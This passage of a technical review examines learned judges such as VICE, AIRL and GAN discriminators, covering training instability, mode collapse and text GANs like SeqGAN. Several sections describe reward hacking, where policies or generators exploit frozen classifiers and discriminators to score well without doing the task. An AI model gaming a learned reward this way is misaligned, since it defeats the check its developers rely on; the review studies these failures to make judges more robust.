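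The experiments compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on the success examples and states from a random policy, and then frozen. A simulated four-legged "ant" started 3 metres from its goal. It finished at an average distance of 2.71 with the frozen classifier, which was barely any progress, and 0.64 with VICE. A robot arm pushing an object left it 0.25 from the target with the frozen classifier and 0.09 with VICE. In a small maze the distances were 0.35 and 0.20, but the five runs varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. On the ant and pushing tasks, VICE also beat a reward based on the true position, probably because that reward was zero outside the goal region, while the classifier's score rose gradually as the ant or object approached it.

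This comparison is good evidence that retraining helps the policy, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the new negatives, because VICE also builds its classifier differently. VICE needed many success examples, from 500 for the ant to 10,000 for the pushing task.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, applied the method to a real robot arm with a camera, using only 80 success images per task. They added a second source of corrections by having a person judge, at fixed intervals, whether one image from the robot showed a success. They got the best results by asking about the state with the highest score since the last question, because a policy seeks out high scores and only a state with a high score can be a false success. Asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain, a common approach in active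 learning (the field concerned with choosing which examples to label), worked poorly.

They tested four ways of training the classifier, with ten trials of the finished policy on each task:

| Task | Frozen classifier | Policy's states as negatives | Human answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
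| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The frozen classifier never worked on the real robot. In simulation it succeeded in some runs, so exploitation is common but not certain. Automatic negatives alone and human answers alone each worked on some tasks and failed on others. Combining them succeeded every time with 25 to 75 human answers per task, far fewer than the thousands of steps the robot took. However, the success rates come from only ten trials and measure the finished policies. They don't show whether a new policy could exploit the final classifier if it were frozen.

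### Successes among the negatives

VICE labels every state that the policy visits as a failure. Most of these labels are right early in training, but many are wrong by the end, when the policy often succeeds. The judge therefore gets worse at recognising success as the policy improves. If all successes look alike and the policy succeeds half the time, the best ordinary classifier gives a success a score of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the score falls to 0.53.

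In Singh and colleagues' combined method, when the person said "failure", nothing changed, because the image was already among the negatives. When the person said "success", the image was added to the positives. The automatic negatives dealt with exploits, and the person's answers kept real successes from being treated as exploits.

A statistical correction can do part of this work without a person. It comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and a mixed set that nobody has labelled, and *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) applies it to learned rewards. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) sets out the mathematics. Let R(s) be the classifier's score, and suppose that a share η of the unlabelled states are successes. The average of any quantity over the unlabelled states is then η times its average over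 successes plus (1 − η) times its average over failures. Rearranging this gives the failures' part of the loss without anyone having to identify a failure:

(1 − η) · E_failures[−log(1 − R)] = E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R)] − η · E_successes[−log(1 − R)]

The subtraction uses the known successes to stand in for the unknown ones, and it removes the penalty that the unknown ones would otherwise cause. In the example where half of the attempts succeed, setting η = 0.5 cancels the penalty on successes exactly and raises their best score from 0.67 to 1.

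The correction requires someone to supply η. "Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience" uses 0.5 throughout for a fixed dataset, but in an alternation the true share of successes changes as the policy learns. If it reaches 90% while η stays at 0.5, the optimal score for a success drops to 0.56, hardly better than without the correction. If the true share is only 10%, the subtraction removes too much, and the loss can fall without limit as the score approaches 1. The correction also cannot help when an exploit looks just like the success images. The classifier will score it as a success, and only outside information, such as a person's answer, can expose it.

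### Judges that learn the wrong difference

A discriminator learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may have nothing to do with the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) call this a critical vulnerability of adversarial imitation. A discriminator that works from camera images tends to pick up accidental visual features of the expert's recordings. If the lighting was different on the day the expert was filmed, for example, the discriminator can recognise all the robot's images by the lighting, and the robot gets a low reward whatever it does. They constrain the discriminator's training to keep it focused on features relevant to the task. With this constraint, robots learned manipulation tasks from images of human operators' demonstrations, and the method clearly outperformed both standard GAIL and behavioural cloning.

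*SeMAIL* (2023) shows the effect in a controlled setting. The expert and the learner, both simulated cheetahs, performed the same task in front of different video backgrounds. A discriminator whose input included the background gave the learner's behaviour a probability close to zero of being the expert's, so the learner got almost no useful signal. When the discriminator received only the cheetah's body, separated from the background, the probability rose to nearly 0.5, and the policy moved towards the expert's behaviour.

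In these cases the score is useless for training the policy, which can't change the background. An irrelevant feature that the policy *can* change is worse because it allows reward hacking, where the policy earns reward for imitating the feature instead of doing the task.

A value near 0.5 does not prove success either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a robot benchmark based on a table-top ball game, reports a GAIL policy that played badly even though training was numerically stable and the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, which in theory means that the policy has nearly matched the expert. Direct examination of the discriminator showed that its score fell steadily as the distance between the player's peg and the ball grew. It had learned a sensible feature of good play, but the differences in score were small and the policy did not use them. The discriminator may also have been telling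 the two players apart partly by the size of their movements. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on a discriminator's logit, also warns that discriminator accuracy and task success can diverge.

### Separating the reward from the policy

Even a discriminator that has learned only relevant features ends at 0.5 everywhere if the policy matches the expert, and so can't serve as a reward for anyone else. Finn and colleagues proposed a way round this for policies whose probabilities can be computed. These include language models that write one word at a time, but not ordinary GAN generators. They put the known probability q into the discriminator and let the network learn only the remaining part, f:

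D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

The logit of this discriminator is f − log q. The best logit is log p − log q, so the best f is log p, whatever the generator does. In the earlier example, a language model's reference answers are 70% detailed and 30% brief. Once the model matches them, D is 0.5 for both kinds, but f is still −0.36 for detailed answers and −1.20 for brief ones.

The paper proves that a GAN of this form is equivalent to an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning. That method assumes experts choose each course of action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so log p is the reward plus a constant. The policy is then trained to maximise the average of f − log q, which encourages both a high learned reward and varied behaviour.

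However, f still measures how common something is in the reference data, which is the same as quality only if the assumption about experts holds. Like D in an ordinary GAN, f is also undetermined for exploits that appear in neither the policy's outputs nor the reference data.

Finn and colleagues' paper was theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the idea and found that judging whole episodes at once worked only on the simplest of their benchmark tasks. Their own method, AIRL, judges single steps, with

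D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. This trains well, but at the optimum f is simply the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that action. A reward like that tells a new policy to copy the expert's moves, even where a change in the environment has made them useless.

There is a general reason for this. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function of the state, doesn't change which policy is best. Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish between the original reward and any of these altered versions. In a different environment, however, the altered versions can lead to different behaviour. AIRL deals with this by splitting f into two parts:

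f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb the unwanted addition, and g, which depends only on the state, is the reward to keep. Fu, Luo and Levine prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and a chain of shared predecessor states links all the environment's states. The proof also assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy.

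Of the work covered here, their transfer tests come closest to testing a reusable judge, because they trained a new policy on the learned reward in a changed environment. In one test, they moved the wall in a maze to block the expert's route. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the new policy to the goal. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged it to take the old route.

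In the other test, they disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs after learning the reward. With a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its two hind legs, and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316. The policy GAIL had trained on the intact ant scored −59 on the disabled one, although this tested the transfer of the policy and not of GAIL's discriminator.

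The learned reward still worked for training a new policy in a new body, but optimising it gave less than half the score that optimising the true reward gave. Restricting the reward to depend only on states can also lower the score when the body stays the same. On a running task with a simulated cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions, slightly more than the expert, and 892 with a state-only reward.

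## Why the alternation becomes unstable, and what steadies it

GAIL, VICE and AIRL all update a discriminator and a policy (the generator) in turn. The two often fail to settle, although the theory behind these methods assumes that they eventually do. The scores may keep swinging back and forth, the discriminator may become so accurate that its scores stop helping the generator, or the generator may keep producing the same few outputs. Each failure also damages the judge, and a remedy can make training stable without making the judge more reliable.

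### Circling around the solution

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a tiny GAN that never settles. Every reference example is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number, θ, which is its only parameter. The discriminator's only parameter is a slope ψ, and it gives an output y the logit ψy, where a high logit means "probably genuine". The reference example always gets a logit of 0, so the GAN objective becomes

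V = −log 2 + log(1 − σ(ψθ))

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. With very small steps, the two parameters change at the rates

dθ/dt = ψ · σ(ψθ) and dψ/dt = −θ · σ(ψθ)

Both rates are zero only at θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat. Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The generator's output is too high, so the discriminator develops a negative slope, which gives lower numbers better scores, and θ starts to fall. The slope steepens until θ reaches 0. The generator is then exactly right, but the slope is at its steepest, so θ keeps falling to −1. By then the slope has flattened, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

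Multiplying the first rate by θ and the second by ψ and adding the products gives zero, so θ² + ψ² never changes. The pair (θ, ψ) moves around a circle and gets no closer to the solution. Near the centre, σ(ψθ) is about ½, which is f′(0), the slope of the loss at a logit of zero. The linearised system has the eigenvalues ±i·f′(0), or ±0.5i. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from the solution grows or shrinks, and here it is zero. The imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.

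Real training takes steps of finite size. If both players update at once, each responding to the other's old value, a step size of 0.1 multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + 0.05²), or about 1.00125, per update. A full circle takes about 126 updates, so the circle gets 17% wider each time round. If the players take turns, as in the usual GAN algorithm, the circle keeps its size. Extra discriminator steps per generator step only speed up the rotation, as long as the steps are small. The non-saturating loss converges to the solution in the limit of very small steps, but Mescheder and colleagues found the convergence extremely slow.

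A judge trained this way ranks outputs differently depending on when training stops. If a developer freezes the discriminator just as the generator matches the data, the discriminator has its steepest slope and gives its highest scores to numbers far from 0, on the side opposite the one the generator came from.

The circling continues because nothing in the discriminator's loss favours a flat slope when the generator is right. A penalty of (γ/2)ψ² supplies what is missing. It adds −γψ to the rate at which ψ changes and moves the eigenvalues to

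−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

The real part is negative for any positive γ, so training that starts near the solution converges if the steps are small enough. With f′(0) = ½ and γ = 1, the square root is zero and both eigenvalues are −½, so this is the critical value of γ at which the rotation disappears. A weaker penalty gives an inward spiral, while a much stronger one slows convergence. With γ = 10, for example, one eigenvalue is −0.025, because the discriminator barely responds to the generator.

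The linearised equations give these results for a step size of 0.1:

| Updates | Penalty | Distance from the solution after 100 updates, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | none | 1.13 |
| Alternating | none | about 1 |
| Simultaneous | γ = 1 | 0.05 |
| Alternating | γ = 1 | 0.05 |

For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared slope of the discriminator's score with respect to its input. They call the penalty R₁ if it applies at the reference examples and R₂ if it applies at the generator's outputs:

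R₁ = (γ/2) · E_p[‖∇d(y)‖²] and R₂ = (γ/2) · E_q[‖∇d(y)‖²]

They prove that either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the data. In their experiments with photographs, the generator quickly came to produce only a few kinds of picture when trained without a penalty. Adding R₁ made training stable, even for faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution.

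However, in their tests on two-dimensional data, the discriminator ended up outputting zero throughout a neighbourhood of the data with either penalty. The generator then stays where it is, but the discriminator can't rank outputs in that neighbourhood.

### A discriminator that is too accurate

A discriminator can also get too far ahead of the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze its generator, and trained a discriminator from scratch. This discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes within 50 updates, even when the generator's images were very good.

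One explanation for the instability is geometric. A generator that turns a short list of random numbers into a picture with many more pixels can only reach a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures, and real photographs probably lie on a thin sheet too. Two such sheets rarely coincide, just as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points. A discriminator can therefore output 1 all around one sheet and 0 all around the other, except where they cross. Its output is then constant around almost every generated picture, so the generator has no slope to follow.

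They also prove a version for discriminators that are only nearly perfect. If the discriminator's output and slope together differ from those of a perfect discriminator by less than ε, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's outputs depend on its weights. In one of their experiments, the gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. Following the theory's advice to keep the discriminator close to optimal can therefore make the training signal disappear.

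The non-saturating loss prevents the signal from vanishing but has another problem. Arjovsky and Bottou show that, with an optimal discriminator, its update follows the gradient of

KL(q‖p) − 2 · JSD(p, q)

The minus sign means that the second term pushes the two distributions apart. They also prove that small random errors in a nearly perfect discriminator give these updates infinite variance. The proof assumes that the errors in the score and in its slope are independent, which they admit is too strong. But in their measurements, the gradients did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator approached perfection, and following them made the pictures noticeably worse.

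The judge in this situation looks excellent by the usual measure because it classifies everything correctly. But if it gives all the generator's outputs a score of zero, the scores can't show which outputs are better.

**Noise.** One remedy is to add random noise to both the reference examples and the generator's outputs. This blurs the two thin sheets until they overlap, which gives the best discriminator a useful slope. Arjovsky and Bottou warn that the generator's own update must use noisy outputs too. Otherwise the discriminator trains on blurred pictures, so the generator's exact outputs contribute nothing to its loss, yet the generator optimises those exact outputs. The generator can then find adversarial examples, meaningless pictures that score well but barely raise the discriminator's loss. Noise also damps the circling in the one-parameter example, with much the same effect as the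 slope penalty.

**The Wasserstein loss.** Another remedy changes the quantity that the discriminator estimates. The Wasserstein distance between p and q is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the one-parameter example this is simply |θ|. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, in contrast, is log 2 for every θ other than 0, so it doesn't distinguish a generator that is off by 1 from one that is off by 0.001. A Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, computes the distance as

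W(p, q) = max over D of E_p[D(y)] − E_q[D(y)]

where D can output any number but its slope may not exceed 1 anywhere. Without this limit, the discriminator could increase the difference forever just by multiplying its scores.

Developers have three common ways to enforce the limit. The original WGAN clips every weight to a small range. WGAN-GP adds a penalty when the slope differs from 1 at random points on the lines between reference examples and generated outputs. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs. The layers then can't enlarge a difference, and neither can the usual activation functions between them, so the slope of the whole network is at most 1.

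If the judge's slope is limited to 1, an unseen output within distance r of a known exploit can score at most r more than that exploit. This helps against small variations on known exploits, but not against exploits far from everything in the training data. The distance is also measured in pixels or other input features, and a small change in those can make a large difference to quality.

The Wasserstein loss doesn't stop the circling. In the one-parameter example, the best slope jumps from −1 to 1 as θ changes sign, and Mescheder and colleagues prove that a WGAN with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step generally fails to converge there. They acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, but it fails here too, because it draws the slope towards 1 when the solution requires a slope of 0. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still lists noise and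 zero-centred penalties such as R₁ as the two ways to ensure local convergence.

### When the score is a reward

Whether a reinforcement learning policy's training signal vanishes depends on the reward formula. The policy doesn't use the gradient that vanishes in Arjovsky and Bottou's proof.

Two bad outputs with logits of −12 and −9 have discriminator probabilities of 0.000006 and 0.00012. With GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), their rewards differ by about 0.0001, while with the logit as the reward they differ by 3. The logit still separates the outputs, but the difference may not mean much. Both outputs add almost nothing to the discriminator's loss, whichever scores higher, so training has had little effect on their order. Rescaling each batch of rewards to a standard spread would cause the same problem with any of the formulas, because it magnifies tiny differences.

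Using the score as a reward also changes how a generator finds exploits. A gradient through the discriminator gives the small changes to an output that would raise its score, including changes that no person would notice. A policy that learns from samples can exploit an error only after it has produced an output that benefits from it. This probably slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it, since reward hacking still occurred with the frozen classifiers on Singh and colleagues' robot. It also doesn't remove the circling, because policy updates move, on average, in the direction of the gradient of the expected score.

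### Forgetting old exploits

Once the model in the three-answer example has stopped producing exploits, fresh negatives no longer contain any, and nothing keeps the exploit's score low. The standard remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past outputs that the developer mixes into the negatives. Suppose that half the negatives come from the model at the start and half from the model after it has matched the reference:

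| | Detailed | Brief | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Old negatives | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Current negatives | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Best discriminator, D* | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0 |

The exploit now has a defined score of zero. But the detailed answer scores 0.61 and the brief one 0.5, even though the model already produces both at the right rates, because the old model gave too few detailed answers and its outputs still affect the score. If training continues with the same half-and-half mixture of old and new outputs, the two scores become equal only when the model gives 85% detailed answers, compared with 70% in the reference.

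A smaller share of old negatives reduces this bias. If they make up only 10% of the mixture, the exploit still scores zero, the detailed answer scores 0.52, and the model settles at about 72% detailed answers. A real network may learn less from rare examples, so the share can't be arbitrarily small. Valvano and colleagues' fake anchors avoid the bias because they consist only of bad examples, but somebody has to think of those examples, whereas a buffer collects its examples automatically. A limited buffer that discards its oldest examples will eventually lose the exploit too.

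Replay resembles fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always respond to each other's last move can cycle forever. If they respond to averages, each move's share of their past play approaches one third, which is the equilibrium. The averages approach an equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. A GAN has far more possible moves, but *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) uses related ideas and proves that training converges to an equilibrium between mixtures of strategies when the networks are "semi-shallow". The proof doesn't cover ordinary GAN networks, though the paper reports better stability or less loss of variety with them.

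A replay buffer implements only half of fictitious play, because the generator still trains against only the newest discriminator. Fictitious GAN, a method cited in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), trains GANs with historical models. Olsson and colleagues found that discriminators trained against ten past generators could still judge early outputs, which also supports using old negatives.

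In the one-parameter example, however, old negatives turn the circle into a slow outward spiral, even with very small steps, because they make the discriminator respond partly to where the generator used to be. A slope penalty with γ = 1 restores convergence, so it makes sense to combine the two remedies.

### Too little variety and too little data

A generator may concentrate on whichever output currently scores highest, then move to another when the discriminator lowers that score. This is called mode collapse, and it also harms the judge. If the generator produces only a few kinds of output at a time, the judge trains on only a few kinds of negative, and its scores for everything else are extrapolations.

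One might hope that a discriminator would always detect missing variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that a small one can't. Imagine a generator that can produce only m different outputs, which someone drew at random from the true distribution. If m is larger than about

N · log N / ε²

times a constant, then with high probability no discriminator with N parameters can tell this generator from the true distribution by more than a margin of ε. Showing the discriminator more reference examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its own size.

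The bound is too large to explain why a generator would collapse to a handful of pictures, since for a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, N/ε² is already 100 million outputs. But the theorem does mean that a discriminator's failure to find any difference is weak evidence that the generator covers everything in the reference data.

A very powerful discriminator has the opposite problem. Arora and colleagues consider two separate samples from the same high-dimensional bell curve. No point occurs in both, so a discriminator that can be any function can separate them perfectly, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the samples is log 2, its maximum. A discriminator that has memorised its reference examples will reject new examples that are just as genuine. It would also rate a generator that merely copies the reference examples as perfect.

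Scores on held-out reference examples reveal this kind of overfitting. Arora and colleagues show that a large enough training sample prevents it. A discriminator's results on its training sample carry over to the true distributions if the sample has at least roughly N · log N / ε² examples, again up to a constant. A judge built from a language model may have billions of parameters and only thousands of reference answers. It may still generalise well, as large networks often do, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

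The same paper suggests training several generators and discriminators together. A mixture of enough generators can reach an approximate equilibrium in which no discriminator of a given size does much better than guessing. Memory limited the experiments to about five of each. On CIFAR-10, where real pictures have an Inception Score of 11.24, five pairs of a standard image GAN reached 7.72. One pair reached 7.16, and one pair with five times as many parameters reached 7.34, so the gain didn't come from size alone. These scores again measure the generators, so they don't show whether a group of discriminators is harder to exploit.

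### Games without an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. One exists if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and in it the discriminator gives everything the same score. Real generators usually can't reproduce the data exactly, and Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that the game may then have no equilibrium.

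A one-dimensional case of their theorem shows why. Let the reference data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The generator can produce a bell curve centred anywhere, but its standard deviation can't exceed 1. The closest it can get is a curve with standard deviation 1 centred on 0. The best discriminator against this generator has the logit

d(y) = −log 2 + (3/8)y²

The discriminator gives the centre a score of 0.33 and an output of 3 a score of 0.94, because the generator produces too few outputs that far out. The score approaches 1 as y grows, even where there are almost no reference data. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can improve its score by moving its whole curve far from the data. So even a flawless discriminator, trained against the best available generator, is easy to exploit once frozen.

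Farnia and Ozdaglar then tested this on real GANs. They trained three kinds of GAN, two with Wasserstein losses and one with spectral normalisation, on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze each discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. In all six experiments the generator's loss fell quickly, and the pictures completely lost their quality.

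This is reward hacking of a frozen discriminator by the generator it was trained with, and two common stabilising methods, a gradient penalty and spectral normalisation, did not prevent it. The test is harsher than typical RLHF because the generators had no KL penalty to keep them near their starting point. But it shows directly that a discriminator can guide a generator to good pictures and still be unreliable as soon as its updates stop.

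The paper offers a weaker kind of equilibrium. Before the generator's loss is computed, the discriminator may adjust to the generator's change, at a cost that grows with the distance it moves:

V_prox(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − (λ/2) · ‖D′ − D‖²

The distance compares the slopes of the two discriminators on the reference data. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes the result as a spectrum. A very large λ keeps the discriminator from adjusting and recovers the Nash equilibrium, while λ = 0 lets it respond fully to every change in the generator.

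When Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing experiment with λ = 0.1, the pictures kept their quality. The discriminator made 50 temporary updates before each generator update and then returned to its frozen weights. A developer could in principle use a saved judge this way, but the temporary updates would require the reference data and the policy's current outputs, so the judge would no longer really be frozen.

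They also used the idea throughout training, with 20 discriminator updates per generator update. This raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 4.16 to 4.56 for a small WGAN and from 2.52 to 4.23 for a larger one. Ordinary training used only 5 discriminator updates, so some of the gain may come from the extra updates.

### R3GAN

By the 2020s, many researchers regarded GANs as hard to train and had moved to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that GANs don't deserve this reputation. Their model, R3GAN, combines a relativistic loss with both the R₁ and the R₂ penalty.

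A relativistic discriminator compares a reference example y⁺ with a generated output y⁻ and minimises

−log σ(d(y⁺) − d(y⁻))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, with the reference example in place of the preferred answer. The generator's loss is the same with the two scores swapped. This design is meant to prevent mode collapse. An ordinary discriminator may separate real from generated examples with a single boundary, and the generator can succeed by moving all its outputs to one place just across that boundary. This no longer works when each output is compared with individual reference examples from all over the data. Earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite proves that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima and that the relativistic loss has none that correspond to missing modes.

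Under the relativistic loss, the ideal score is still the ordinary logit plus a constant, because the ideal difference between the scores of any two outputs is the difference between their values of log(p/q). The ideal score is therefore still flat when p and q match perfectly.

The relativistic loss doesn't stop the circling either. In the one-parameter case, the reference example always scores 0, so the relativistic loss gives the same updates as the ordinary loss. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss on its own doesn't always converge, and that adding R₁ or R₂ gives convergence near the solution.

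They tested the combinations on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of picture, each made of three handwritten digits. A pretrained classifier counted how many kinds the generator produced, and the KL divergence measured how unevenly it produced them:

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.93 |
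| Relativistic | R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary | R₁ only | training diverged | – |

Training with R₁ alone can fail despite its local guarantee, because training doesn't start near the solution. R₁ controls the slope only at the reference examples. When training diverged, the slope at the generator's outputs exploded, and for the relativistic loss no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. This matters for making a judge hard to exploit, since exploits are also found among the generator's outputs, where R₁ has little effect.

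With the stable loss, the researchers could then rebuild StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, without its many special tricks. They measured the quality of generated faces with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a pretrained classifier finds in real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better. StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52, and removing its tricks raised this to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and a modern network architecture then lowered it to 7.05. Most of the gain in quality came from the architecture, although the researchers say they could only upgrade it because training had become stable. With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet pictures it scored 2.09, slightly better than a leading diffusion model's 2.23, and it needed one pass through the network, while the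 diffusion model needed 79.

This is good evidence that image GANs can be stable without a collection of tricks. The researchers didn't test larger ImageNet pictures or text-to-image generation, and they evaluated only the generator. Unlike Farnia and Ozdaglar, they didn't freeze the discriminator and train against it.

Others have since adopted the recipe. *GAS* (2025) uses it to train a solver for diffusion models, and *RelA-Diffusion* (2026) uses a relativistic loss with both penalties to produce synthetic PET scans from MRI scans. The recipe still needs some tuning. For a GAN baseline in reinforcement learning, *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) tried several penalty strengths and schedules before choosing one that fell from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) adapted R3GAN to fill in missing values in time series, with added losses for accuracy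 and for matching frequencies, but reports a negative result.

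## The first attempts with text, and why they fell short

GANs did not work nearly as well for text as for pictures. Researchers built many text GANs between 2016 and 2020, and careful comparisons found most of them no better than ordinary language models. These results are dated because the models were tiny by present standards, but anyone who trains a language model against a discriminator today faces the same obstacles.

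### Why words are harder than pixels

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient may show that a slightly darker pixel would raise the score, and the generator can make that change. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, point out that such small adjustments make little sense for text, because the vocabulary probably contains no token that differs from the current one by that amount. The generator also picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through a random pick.

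One way round this is to let the generator output a blend, such as 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", so that small changes are possible again. Gumbel-softmax, a well-known technique of this kind, makes the gradient less noisy but biased (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019, *Training Language GANs from Scratch*). Blends may also make the generator's output easy to distinguish from real text. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, describes a system whose discriminator compares the generator's probabilities with real text coded as exact zeros and ones. The discriminator could detect this difference without learning anything about language.

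The alternative is to use the score as a reward, as GAIL does for robots. The gradient then needs only the probabilities of the words the generator picked. However, the discriminator gives one score to a whole sentence. If a sentence of 20 words gets a low score because of one bad word, the score doesn't identify that word, and training makes the 19 good ones less likely too. These errors average out over many sentences, but the updates are very noisy.

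### How SeqGAN works

SeqGAN was meant to solve a problem called exposure bias. Ordinary language models learn by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability of each word in the training text given the real words before it. When such a model writes, it continues from its own words, so its mistakes can build up as they do in behavioural cloning. A GAN's generator learns from text it wrote itself, so it should learn to handle its own mistakes.

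Yu and colleagues' procedure, which many later text GANs followed, goes like this:

1. Train the generator on the reference text by maximum likelihood.
2. Let it write sentences, and train the discriminator to tell these from the reference sentences.
3. Let the generator write a new sentence. At each position, keep the words so far and have the generator finish the sentence N times. The average score of these "rollouts" is the value of the latest word.
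4. Make each word more or less likely according to its value.
5. After one or more generator updates, have the generator write as many new negatives as there are reference sentences, and retrain the discriminator on both. Then return to step 3.

In symbols, the value of the word in position t of a sentence of T words is

Q_t = (1/N) · Σ D(yⁿ), where y¹ to y^N are the N finished sentences

and for the last word it is simply D(y). The generator's weights then move in the direction

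Σ_t Q_t · ∇ log G(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where G is the probability that the generator gives to the word. Suppose the sentence so far is "The surfer rides a". If the rollouts after "wave" score 0.6 on average and those after "toaster" score 0.1, "wave" gets a much stronger push. The rollouts solve part of the credit problem, but they are expensive. With ten per position, a 20-word sentence requires 190 extra completions.

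Yu and colleagues tested this on artificial data. A network with random weights, called the oracle, produced 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as reference data. The oracle could also compute the probability of any sequence, so they used it to grade the generator's output, much as Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model. The grade was the average negative log-probability, so lower was better. Maximum likelihood scored 9.04 and SeqGAN scored 8.74. Yu and colleagues also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether poems came from a person or a machine. The experts attributed 60% of the real poems to a person, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of those from maximum likelihood.

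The oracle experiments also showed that if the generator made many updates for each discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but training then became unstable. The paper attributes this to the discriminator gradually providing a "misleading signal". Training the discriminator more and giving it more varied negative examples made training more stable.

### Better sentences, or just fewer of them?

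The oracle's grade has a serious flaw. If p is the oracle's distribution and q the generator's, the grade is

−E_q[log p(y)] = KL(q‖p) + H(q)

where H(q), the entropy, measures how varied the generator's output is. A generator can therefore improve its grade by becoming more like the oracle or simply by becoming less varied. In the earlier example with 70% detailed and 30% brief answers, a model that matches the reference perfectly gets a grade of 0.61, while a model that gives only detailed answers gets 0.36, which counts as better.

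Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed how much this matters. Any language model has a simple control for variety, the sampling temperature α. It raises each next-word probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to add up to 1. At α = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. Low temperatures give safer, more repetitive text. On the oracle task, turning down the temperature of an ordinary language model was enough to beat every GAN in the comparison:

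| Model | Oracle's grade (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, α = 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, whose generator also sees the discriminator's internal features | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.001 | 4.58 |

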